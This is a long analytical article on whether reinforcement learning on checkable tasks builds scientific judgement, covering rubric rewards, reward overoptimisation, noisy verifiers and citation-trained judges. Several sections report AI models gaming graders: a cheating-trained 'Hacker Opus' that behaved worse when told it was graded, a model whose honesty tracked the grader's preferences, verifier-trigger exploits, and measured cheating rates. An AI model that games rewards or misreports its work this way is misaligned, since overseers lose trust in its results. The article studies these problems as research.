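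On long tasks, an increase in reliability can amount to a new ability. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, and a model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If RL raises its reliability at each step to 90%, it will succeed about 12% of the time. RL hasn't taught the model any new steps, but in practice the model can now prove something it couldn't prove before. Tests with short problems and 64 attempts would miss this effect.

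For scientific judgement, performance on a single attempt is usually what matters. The 64 attempts help only if somebody can pick out the right one, and picking out the best research problem takes the same judgement that the model is being asked to show. If a model's first suggestion is good only 20% of the time, raising that to 60% would be a great improvement, whether or not it counts as a new ability. But the loss of variety could harm research, because the model may stop trying the approach that would have led to a discovery.

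### Which habits reinforcement learning can spread

A simple model of RL makes it clearer when a habit learned on checkable tasks will spread. Suppose a share $p$ of a model's attempts have some trait, such as checking an answer before giving it. Attempts with the trait succeed with probability $r_1$, and the others succeed with probability $r_0$. If each update makes an attempt more likely in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average, then one update with step size $\eta$ changes the share by

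$$\Delta p=\eta\,p(1-p)(r_1-r_0)$$

This is a special case of the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait. If 10% of attempts include a check, and checking raises the success rate from 40% to 60%, the share of attempts that include one grows by $0.018\eta$. If only one attempt in 1,000 includes a check, the share grows 90 times more slowly, and if none do, it doesn't grow.

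The equation doesn't require the trait to cause the success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a small simulation in which the reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, and the trait was merely correlated with that quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and became rarer when it was negative.

Training on checkable problems could improve scientific judgement if that judgement helps to solve them. A model that can tell which proof strategies are promising will finish more proofs, so training on proofs should favour that ability. But the same training might also favour habits that are harmful in research, such as persisting with a problem for too long. Every competition problem has a solution that a contestant can find in the time available, so persisting is often right.

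*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) comes closest to testing this kind of decision. In its artificial problems, an agent tries to open chests. A key usually works, but sometimes the agent should give up on the key and use a hammer. The paper examines what the agent does after it has seen the key fail twice.

Before RL, models that had seen enough examples in pretraining estimated the odds with an average error of less than two percentage points, but they split their choices between the tools in about the proportions they had seen. RL made them switch tools more often where switching increased the reward and stop switching where it didn't. On new problems, this closed between 74% and 95% of the gap in reward between the original model and the best possible policy. The habit of switching after the usual tool failed also carried over to cases in which the model had never tried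 the action it needed.

When switching was already rare, RL made it rarer. The key usually worked, so training kept rewarding it and reduced the model's small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

A scientist deciding whether to abandon a failing approach faces a similar choice. These results suggest that a model could learn a general sense of when to change course, even from problems quite unlike those where it will need it. However, the training has to include enough problems on which giving up leads to a reward. Solvable exercises with one standard method each would probably teach a model to persist.

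### Varied training and larger models

Developers now train models on many kinds of task, and the same equation suggests why this could help. A trick might raise success by 30 points on one kind of problem and do nothing elsewhere, while a general habit raises it by 10 points on every kind. If all the training is on the first kind, the trick has three times the habit's advantage. If the training covers ten kinds equally, including the first, the trick raises average success by only 3 points while the habit still raises it by 10, so the habit spreads faster.

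*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) gives a fuller version of this mathematics. It predicts that, with the same total computation, more varied training will favour strategies that work across environments. This supports Amodei's hope that RL will generalise once it covers enough tasks, as pretraining did with GPT-2.

Good judgement works across environments, but so does reward-seeking, where the model tries to work out what the grader will accept and then produces it. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post that used a simplified mathematical model, arrived at a similar hypothesis, that enough variety in the training can make reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare. A reward-seeking model might appear to have excellent judgement on every task with a grader but be of little help on tasks without one.

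Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment that shows how sharp the boundary between graded tasks and ordinary requests can be. Researchers at Anthropic, led by Richard Qi, deliberately trained a Claude model on the worst practice tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The resulting model, Hacker Opus, learned to cheat on other graded tasks too. On ordinary requests it behaved no worse than the usual version; for instance, it still refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it would do things it normally refused if the prompt stated that it would be graded and it could see the grader.

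So the model had apparently learned to treat graded tasks as a separate category. Good habits might also stay within such a category, so that a model checks its work carefully when it expects a test but not when a colleague asks which experiment to run next. The evidence for this is indirect, because Hacker Opus's earlier training in good behaviour could have kept its new habits from spreading beyond graded tasks, and no comparable training would keep a model from being careful.

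Training on realistic open-ended situations seems to carry over more widely. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI, used RL to encourage traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk in settings that included health, science and education. They report that this improved results on over 80% of more than 50 benchmarks, compared with a model trained with the same amount of computation. The improvement extended to subjects outside the training. Like the work on Claude's constitution, this study is more about how a model behaves than what it can do. But it fits the pattern in the chat experiments, where it was practice on open-ended tasks that improved open-ended work.

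Evidence about transfer in the largest models is mostly indirect. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from December 2026, gives figures from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. He compared several models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, with their scores on an index of general capability that Anthropic uses:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
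|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 measures the gains from post-training that SemiAnalysis described. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than the other three models but still scored lower than o1. The effect of RL on large models is clearly not small, whether it adds abilities or only brings them out. But capability indexes are built mostly from checkable benchmarks, so these scores can't show how much of the improvement carried over to tasks without an answer key.

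People who train models also disagree about how to describe what they see. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, September 2026), Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra considered a future in which models become extremely good at everything in a benchmark or training environment but never become as good at real work. He thought this unlikely, because RL already generalises in practice. John Schulman of Thinking Machines agreed that it was the most likely way for progress to disappoint. He added that each new model catches up with people in some areas, but users are then held back by the areas where it has worse judgement or can't check its own work well enough.

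### The missing exchange rate

Such disagreements would be easier to settle with a measured ratio of the gains on uncheckable tasks to the gains on checkable ones, but this ratio is hard to calculate. In Yin and colleagues' main experiment, mathematics practice added 25.6 points on AlpacaEval and 8.2 on MATH500. Dividing the first by the second gives about 3, which would suggest that practising mathematics helped conversation three times as much as it helped mathematics. Huan and colleagues' transferability index divides percentage improvements instead, which gives about 52 for these two tests because the AlpacaEval score started so close to zero.

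Comparing the gain with what direct practice achieves, as in the table of shares above, gives more sensible numbers, but they still range from 6% to 71% depending on the test and the starting model. Nobody can calculate these shares for scientific judgement yet, because there is no established way to train it directly.

Transfer can also be expressed as the number of checkable-task examples needed to improve an uncheckable skill as much as one example of that skill would. Some people who follow this research informally guess, without measurements, that the number is 3 to 10 for closely related skills, such as solving olympiad problems and judging which of two proofs is clearer. Another informal guess, also not based on measurement, is that less than 10% of the gain from training on checkable tasks carries over to tasks without a verifier.

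If the first guess were right and the number stayed constant, mathematics problems would be a much less expensive way to train judgement than research decisions, because ten of them cost far less to grade than one research decision. Judgement would reach a given level later than mathematical skill, but it wouldn't have to level off lower.

Yin and colleagues' results allow a rough check of the exchange rate for conversation. Chat-RM scored 34.8 on AlpacaEval after training on only 1,000 chat prompts. Web-RLVR needed 5,000 questions to reach about the same score, 35.1, so the rate is about 5, well within the guessed range. (Web-RLVR also had four times as many rounds of updates, so comparing computation instead gives a rate of about 4.) But General-Reasoner-4B, trained on 230,000 questions, scored lower than Chat-RM, which implies a rate of more than 230. The two models' training differed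 in other ways, so the exact figure means little, but a rate that climbs this steeply looks like a plateau, where adding checkable questions can't produce the remaining improvement.

Conversation may be a poor guide to scientific judgement, since much of what AlpacaEval rewards, such as tone and a sensible amount of detail, plays no part in mathematics. Choosing a proof strategy and choosing an experiment seem to have more in common. But solving mathematics problems with known answers gives no practice in predicting what other scientists will find useful.

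Measuring the rate for some research decisions would not be very expensive. A developer could train copies of one model on increasing amounts of mathematics and code, then test each copy on the same set of decisions with known outcomes. Zhu and colleagues note that guaranteeing performance on an unfamiliar kind of task requires labelled examples of that task, but the number is manageable if nobody has used them to choose or train the model. By a standard statistical bound, 1,000 independent decisions are enough to say with 95% confidence that a model's true success rate is no more than about 4 percentage points below its test score. Any large AI company could get that many decisions by running overnight experiments, but it would struggle to find a thousand finished research programmes whose results had been fairly judged.

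## Can graders and rubrics stand in for a missing check?

If there are too few finished research programmes to learn from, a developer can have a model grade research plans before anyone carries them out. A grade takes seconds, so feedback is no longer sparse. But the grade is only a proxy for the plan's value, and training pushes the model being trained towards whatever the grader rewards.

### Turning an open-ended answer into a number

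A reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers to give each one a single score. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, argue that such models need many comparisons and tend to pick up superficial preferences, such as one for longer answers. They instead grade answers with a rubric, which is a list of criteria.

In their method, a strong model reads a question and a reference answer and writes between 7 and 20 criteria for that question. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A grader, which is another model, then decides whether an attempt meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

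$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the attempt meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, which is 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for those about avoiding a pitfall. RLVR is the special case where the only criterion is that the answer matches the key. Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single mark out of ten, which worked slightly better overall.

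They tested the trained models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. A model scored 23.9% after training with a grader that had neither a rubric nor a reference answer. Giving the grader only a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, a rubric written without one raised it to 32.0%, and a rubric based on a reference answer raised it to 35.9%. HealthBench also uses rubrics, so these results probably overstate the method's benefit. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, rubrics have since spread to many tasks that lack a verifier, and they also help when used with one.

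A developer can also split a long task into parts and check each one. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) does this for web applications. Some of its criteria cover what should be on the page when it loads, and others cover what should happen when a user clicks a button. This works well for an application because its quality depends mostly on the quality of its parts. It works less well for research, because a project can have a sound method, a sensible budget and a careful analysis and still address a question that didn't need answering.

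### Two proposals and their rewards

Suppose the task is to plan a study of why language models make more mistakes with longer documents. Two proposals might do as follows on a rubric with Gunjal and colleagues' weights:

| Criterion | Weight | Proposal A | Proposal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests at least two competing explanations | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Includes a control that varies only the length | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
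| States in advance which results would count against its explanation | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Fits the computing budget | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Uses models from more than one developer | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids documents the models may have seen in training | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 3.6/4.6 = 0.78 | 2.7/4.6 = 0.59 |

If training compared only these two attempts, their advantages would be 1 and −1, and the update would make proposals like A more likely. With equal weights, both would score 4/6 and the model would learn nothing from them.

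A small change in wording can reverse the ranking. If proposal B adds that it will "also consider other explanations", without testing any, a lenient grader may give it credit for the first criterion. Its reward would rise to 3.7/4.6, or 0.80, and training would then favour B. The rubric also has no criterion for whether the question was worth studying, so this doesn't affect either proposal's reward.

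Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, applied this kind of training to real research. A model extracted a research goal and ten criteria for a good plan from each of thousands of papers. The model under training saw only the goal and wrote a plan. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plan against those criteria. The reward was the share of criteria the plan met, minus 1 if it was longer than 750 words or in the wrong format.

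Machine learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 goals. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and its average mark rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. They thought its plans would usually lead to better results, but found them less feasible and less clear about what to do. A version trained only on medical papers improved by 15% on machine learning goals, as graded by a panel of leading models, so some of what it learned was not specific to medicine.

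This is good evidence that rubrics can improve research planning. But nobody carried out the plans, and Goel and colleagues deliberately left people to decide which goals were new and valuable. They also suggest the training may have drawn out abilities the model already had.

### Why optimising a proxy eventually hurts

The attempt with the highest score is usually both good and lucky. Suppose a score is the real quality plus an independent error that varies just as much, and both follow bell curves. An attempt that scores two points above average has an expected quality only one point above average. Choosing higher-scoring attempts therefore still improves quality, but by less than it raises the score. Quality starts to fall if the grader badly overrates some rare attempts and the optimisation becomes strong enough to find them.

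Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive, so they treated a large reward model's scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's comparisons to serve as proxies, then optimised answers against the proxies using either RL or best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a model generates $n$ answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest.

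Both methods change how likely each answer is. The researchers measured the distance $d$ from the starting model as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$d=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ is the optimised one. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the KL divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. If the starting model's true reward is set to zero, the true reward at distance $d$ is approximately

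$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ how quickly the proxy's flaws erode them. Both can differ between the two methods. For best-of-$n$, the slope of the curve is $\alpha-2\beta d$, so the peak is at

$$d^*=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad R^*=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

At twice the peak distance, the whole gain has disappeared. For example, if $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the peak is at a distance of 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Choosing from more makes the result worse. The same calculation for RL puts the peak at $d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$.

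The proxy's score keeps rising after the peak, so it doesn't show that the peak has passed. Goel and colleagues saw something similar. After about 120 training steps, their grader's scores kept rising but began to diverge from those of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have wrongly raised the weaker grader's scores. The researchers therefore used the version from step 100.

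In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger proxy reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, led to higher true reward, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point had the same effect on true reward as stopping early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

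More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons $M$ and the permitted KL divergence $K$:

$$\text{gain}\propto\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}$$

Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, the comparisons can't support any further optimisation. Doubling the gain means making $\log M$ four times as large, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion. The gain keeps growing, but in practice this would look much like a skill that levels off. The theory assumes that the quality of one answer reveals nothing about another's, so a grader that understood why some research succeeds could do better. Still, the formula closely fitted experiments with real language models that used up to 300,000 comparisons.

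### Noisy graders and exploitable ones

The earlier calculation for random errors in labels treated good and bad outcomes alike, but a verifier may make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe a verifier that accepts a share $\rho_0$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho_1$ of correct ones. If the correct reward is $R^*$, the average reward the model receives is

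$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde R\mid R^*]=\rho_0+(1-\rho_0-\rho_1)R^*$$

The constant $\rho_0$ drops out when training compares attempts with one another, so the errors again only shrink the signal. If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers ($\rho_0 = 0.1$) and rejects 30% of correct ones ($\rho_1 = 0.3$), 60% of the signal remains. A developer who knows both rates can correct for them by subtracting $\rho_0$ from each reward and dividing the result by $1-\rho_0-\rho_1$.

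Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, a Qwen model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when they reversed 30%, so models differ in how much noise they tolerate.

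Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with a verifier that also accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to begin with it, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When the word was "python", the model learned to write something like a program and make up its output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. These accuracies are given by Gupta and Joshi.

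A verifier's error rate at the start of training doesn't predict how much the model will exploit its errors, because an exploitable error can be rare until the model learns to trigger it. As with any behaviour under RL, exploiting an error spreads faster if it is already common and increases the reward a lot. For example, a grader that always gives higher scores to research proposals with fashionable methods would train the model to mention one in every proposal.

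Graders that apply rubrics also make errors that models can exploit. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong grader, then checked the grades with a panel of three leading models. Among the criteria that the weak grader had newly marked as satisfied on medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% early in training and 65% at the end. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak grader had often accepted answers that met only half of a two-part requirement, as in the example with proposal B.

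A strong grader didn't make up for what the rubric left out. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the medical answers of the model trained with the strong grader to the original model's on 85.8% of questions. When it judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong, and the same is surely true of a research plan.

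Newer methods are meant to make rubrics harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) simulates how a model might game a rubric and repairs the rubric before training. *RARE* (2026) replaces criteria that no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones as the model improves. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) ignores a random subset of criteria at each step, so that a model can't rely on a fixed template. These methods should help with known kinds of bad answer, but a rubric still can't reward a quality that neither its writer nor its grader recognises.

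### Models that aim to please the grader

Reward-seeking, where a model works out what its grader wants, doesn't depend on any particular error in the grading.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested for this in OpenAI's o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They took snapshots from an RL run without safety training and fine-tuned two copies of each on made-up documents. One copy of each learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both were then given a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

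Early in the run, the copies broke the promise 40% and 24% of the time respectively. Copies of a late snapshot broke it 87% and 9% of the time. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the late model's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader rewarded. Its preferences in programming style also moved towards the grader's, on average, across 14 tests. The study covers one training run of one model, and safety training might have reduced the effect.

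Current models vary widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios in late 2026, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. This range suggests that cheating isn't an inevitable result of modern training. But in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan warns that even low rates add up, because agents have many chances to cheat in a day. At 0.8%, a model with 100 independent chances has a 55% probability of cheating at least once. These tests also count only cheating that the testers can recognise, and it is much harder to show that a model has oversold a research idea.

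### When the grader needs the skill it is teaching

Grading helps most when judging an answer is easier than producing one, as with a sudoku. But to judge whether a research problem is worth five years of work, a grader has to predict what the research would find and who would use it, which is the same judgement the model being trained is supposed to learn.

Suppose two research directions are worth 4 and 5 points, but the grader and the model being trained both rate the first at 6. The model proposes the first, the grader scores it highly, and each update makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) similarly argues that a model's own performance on a task may limit how well it can judge that task.

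Self-grading isn't completely circular, because a model's considered judgement can be better than its first idea. Gupta and Joshi describe studies that rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. On a small set of competition problems, this raised one model's score from 12.9% to 40.2%. In a larger run, however, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. Self-grading can apparently bring a model's typical answer closer to its best judgement, but it can't correct mistakes in that judgement.

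Graders without an answer key are also less reliable on harder problems and on answers from stronger models, where they would be most useful. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, such a grader rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of those to the hardest quarter. As the model producing the answers got stronger, the share of wrong answers the grader caught fell from 68% to 17%.

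One solution is to tell the grader how the research turned out. Goel and colleagues did something close to this by taking their rubrics from finished papers that the model writing the plan couldn't see. The grader was a copy of that model and had no better judgement, but the rubrics gave it information the model lacked. A developer could go further and base the reward on a project's later success, for example on its citations. However, outcomes are known only for research that somebody did, and a better plan might lose marks for differing from the published one. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found this problem with short factual questions, where graders that relied on reference answers gave low scores to correct answers missing from the references.

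Combining many weak graders would work very well if their errors were independent. If nine graders are each right 75% of the time, a majority of them will be right about 95% of the time. But *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models on 1,000 items and found that all nine were wrong on 51 of them, where independent errors would have led to fewer than one such case. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula turns this into the number of independent votes that $k$ graders are worth:

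$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\times0.391}$$

For nine graders, this is 2.18, and with an unlimited number of equally correlated graders it would be only about 2.6. Models trained on much the same text probably judge research in many of the same ways, and combining their grades doesn't remove this overlap.

People can supply judgements that don't come from a model, and a developer may not need many. Goel and colleagues allowed 45 minutes for each comparison of two plans. Gao and colleagues' reward models needed 2,000 comparisons before they learned much, which would take 1,500 hours at that rate. If experts agree with their field's shared opinion 75% of the time, as the conference reviewers did, they would need to make four times as many comparisons to match the value of error-free labels. That would take 6,000 hours, which a large AI company could easily pay for.

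The developer would have to use the experts' time carefully. Gupta and Joshi report that in one study, buying correct labels for 20% of problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted the purchases, but not when they chose problems at random. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using a perfect verifier at every tenth step was enough to delay learning where it would otherwise have plateaued. Preventing a collapse took a perfect verifier at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the word that triggered the error. A few expert opinions can therefore steer a grader that is roughly right, but they offer little protection once a model has found something the grader badly overrates.

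Experts would also pass on their blind spots to a model, such as the conference reviewers' weakness at picking the best papers. To do much better than a typical reviewer, the model would need information about how research turned out.

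## Can scientific judgement be learned from the record of past research?

It can take years to find out how a research project turned out, but the outcomes of old projects are already known. A developer can hide the outcome of a past project, ask a model to predict it and score the answer immediately, which turns judgement into a task with a verifier. The dataset can also be very large, because there are millions of old papers and nobody has to grade them again.

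The outcome might be a paper's citations, the result of an experiment or the journal that accepted the work. Citations are evidence about which ideas other scientists will use, and experimental results are evidence about which approaches will work. Journals' decisions reflect what editors and reviewers in the field valued at the time.

### Training a judge on citations

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* is the largest attempt. The researchers took 2.1 million papers from the public archive arXiv and paired papers from the same narrow subfield and about the same date. They kept a pair if one paper had at least 8 more citations than the other and the difference was at least 30% of the larger count. This gave 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics. The model, Scientific Judge, reads the title and abstract of each paper in a pair, reasons about them and predicts which paper has more citations. It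 learns by RL, with the same rewards and group comparison as in the prime-number example.

In the main test, the model has to pick the more-cited paper from a pair in which one has at least twice as many citations as the other. It sees each pair in both orders and has to be right both times, so guessing at random each time would score 25%, and always choosing the first paper would score zero. The smallest model rose from 5.3% to 61.9%, but its starting score was well below 25%, which suggests that it had mostly been choosing by position and that part of its gain came from no longer doing so.

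The best trained model, based on Qwen3-30B, scored 82.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training and did better in computer science. The difference of 11 pairs in 1,000 is too small to show that one model is better overall, but matching a leading model with one of 30 billion weights is a good result. Each doubling of the training data raised accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points.

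| Test of the Qwen3-30B judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs like those in training | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| 904 pairs of papers from 2025, later than any in training | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| 160 pairs of biology papers from another archive | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| 611 pairs of conference submissions, compared by review score | 76.8% | 88.5% |

The gain in biology is nine pairs. The test on review scores is easier than it looks because it compares highly rated submissions with poorly rated ones, typically 6.1 points apart on a ten-point scale. Reviewers at the 2014 NeurIPS conference were good at spotting poor papers, so reviews and citations should agree most on pairs like these.

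The researchers also trained judges on computer science alone. The Qwen3-30B judge trained this way improved by 6.5 points in physics, about 39% of the 16.8-point gain from training on every field. The computer science data were only a tenth of the total, which may explain some of the difference. With Qwen2.5-32B, training on computer science alone worked as well as training on every field. Evidently, some of what predicts citations is common to many fields.

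### Training a model to propose ideas

A 4-billion-weight version of the judge then supplied the reward for a second model, Scientific Thinker, which proposes follow-ups to recent papers. It writes eight ideas for each paper, and the judge compares all 28 pairs. An idea's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins.

To test the result, the researchers had three leading models vote on which of two ideas would get more citations. The vote favoured the larger trained model's idea over the original model's for 81.5% of 200 papers, and for 83.0% of another 200 that came out after the training period.

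However, when the researchers trained a model using a judge that had not been trained on citations, the model's ideas still won 73.0% and 70.5% of the time. Between 60% and 75% of the advantage over an even 50% split therefore came without any information about past outcomes. Ideas optimised to score well with one language model seem fairly likely to score well with three others.

### Predicting which approach will work

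Experimental results depend much less on fashion. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods that a paper had compared on the same benchmarks, and had language models predict which method did better on more of them. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and let it search older papers. On 1,585 new pairs, each with at least one method from after the model's training data ended, accuracy rose from about 52% to 77%.

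Twenty-five researchers also judged 45 of the pairs, with five researchers assigned to each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs, and the system was right on 29. Choosing the best researcher on each topic with hindsight would have raised the human score to 27. The system's lead of seven pairs over the majority vote is encouraging, but 45 pairs is a small test.

The same examples improved GPT-3.5, an older model, much less, from 45.0% to 53.7%. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 benefited from better reasoning and more recent knowledge of the field. This fits the idea that a few thousand labels mostly draw out judgement already latent in a model, and do little for a model that has less of it.

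*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses 724 public leaderboards, which rank methods by their benchmark scores, to determine which idea did better in each of 11,488 pairs. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right idea whichever of the two was shown first. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B did no better than chance under this rule. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy to 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5.

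That advantage was mostly limited to ideas close to the training data. The test ideas were new to the model, but they came from the same years and many of the same leaderboards as the training data. On 705 pairs outside language processing, in areas such as speech synthesis and predicting molecular properties, the fine-tuned model scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. Mule and colleagues also tested their models on the pairs from the earlier study. Their best model scored 67.5%, which they compare with 51.4% for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning. The fairer comparison is with the fine-tuned GPT-4.1, which had scored 77%.

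Newer models can forecast the results of experiments without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose changes to programs for eight machine learning tasks, ran the changed programs and asked five models to predict the new scores. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt for 82% of 269 ideas. This figure may slightly overstate its ability, because the researchers had asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse.

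Its predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.49 with the actual changes, meaning that they shared about half their variation. If predictions and results follow bell curves, then

$$\frac{\text{average gain from the idea ranked highest}}{\text{average gain from the best idea}}=\sqrt{R^2}=0.7$$

with both gains measured from the average idea. A developer who could run only one of many proposals would therefore get 70% of the possible benefit by following the model's advice. All five models underestimated how much the ideas would change the scores. Forecasting seems to be harder in the natural sciences, where *SciPredict* (2026) puts models' accuracy at only about 20%.

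### Learning from journals' decisions

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) used the standing of the journal that published each paper. Experts sorted the journals in eight fields into four tiers. A model then read a short pitch containing only the paper's research question and theory, and predicted the journal's tier. Random guessing would score 25%.

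After fine-tuning on between 2,000 and 5,600 pitches per field, the best models scored from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. In management, the best model scored 59.2%. A panel of 48 journal editors and board members scored 41.6% by majority vote, excluding ties, and 11 leading models without this training averaged 31.1%. Like the statistical models of clinicians, a model fitted to many noisy decisions did better than the people who make such decisions.

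The trained models' confidence was also a fair guide to whether they were right. They averaged 94.6% accuracy on the tenth of pitches where they were most confident, so an editor could use them to sort out the clear cases.

It is less certain that the models had learned to recognise quality. The management papers came from only 19 journals, and each journal tends to publish certain subjects and ways of framing a question, so a model could do well by identifying which journal a pitch resembled. Gong and colleagues reply that untrained models stay near chance even though they have probably seen journal rankings. But untrained models haven't seen thousands of pitches labelled by tier, so this doesn't rule out the shortcut. When the researchers cut the pitches down to short statements of the idea, the larger of two models' scores fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but the smaller model's fell from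 57.5% to 33.3%, so the smaller model, at least, had relied heavily on the form of the pitch.

All three studies of fine-tuning found that models did best when they gave a verdict without reasoning first. GPT-4.1 scored 77.0% on the pairs of methods after learning from bare labels, but 48.0% after learning from its own written reasoning. In management, RL with reasoning reached only 40.3%. The reasoning could also be empty. One of Mule and colleagues' models stopped giving reasons during RL. When they penalised short answers, it repeated the same few sentences before its verdict. Another model said it preferred ideas because they were "more recent", although it had no dates.

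This may be a weakness of the models and not of reasoning. In Mule and colleagues' tests, a model trained with RL to reason scored best on unfamiliar pairs. Moving Claude Opus 5.5 from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest raised the $R^2$ from 0.35 to 0.49.

### Fame and fashion

Scientific Judge isn't given authors' names, but a title can reveal who wrote a paper. In one correct prediction, it chose Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models over a paper about extracting information from documents, and its output listed "Institutional and Brand Influence" among the reasons. Using an institution's influence to predict citations is sensible, but it's a poor way to judge an idea.

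The researchers tested for such shortcuts with 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and came from the same subfield and quarter of the year. They matched another 245 pairs closely by topic. Training still improved the two Qwen3 judges by 8 to 12 points, so fame and broad topic can't explain everything they learned. But the controls don't show that the rest is merit, since one of a scientist's papers may get more citations than another because of a better-known co-author, a fashionable method or a memorable name.

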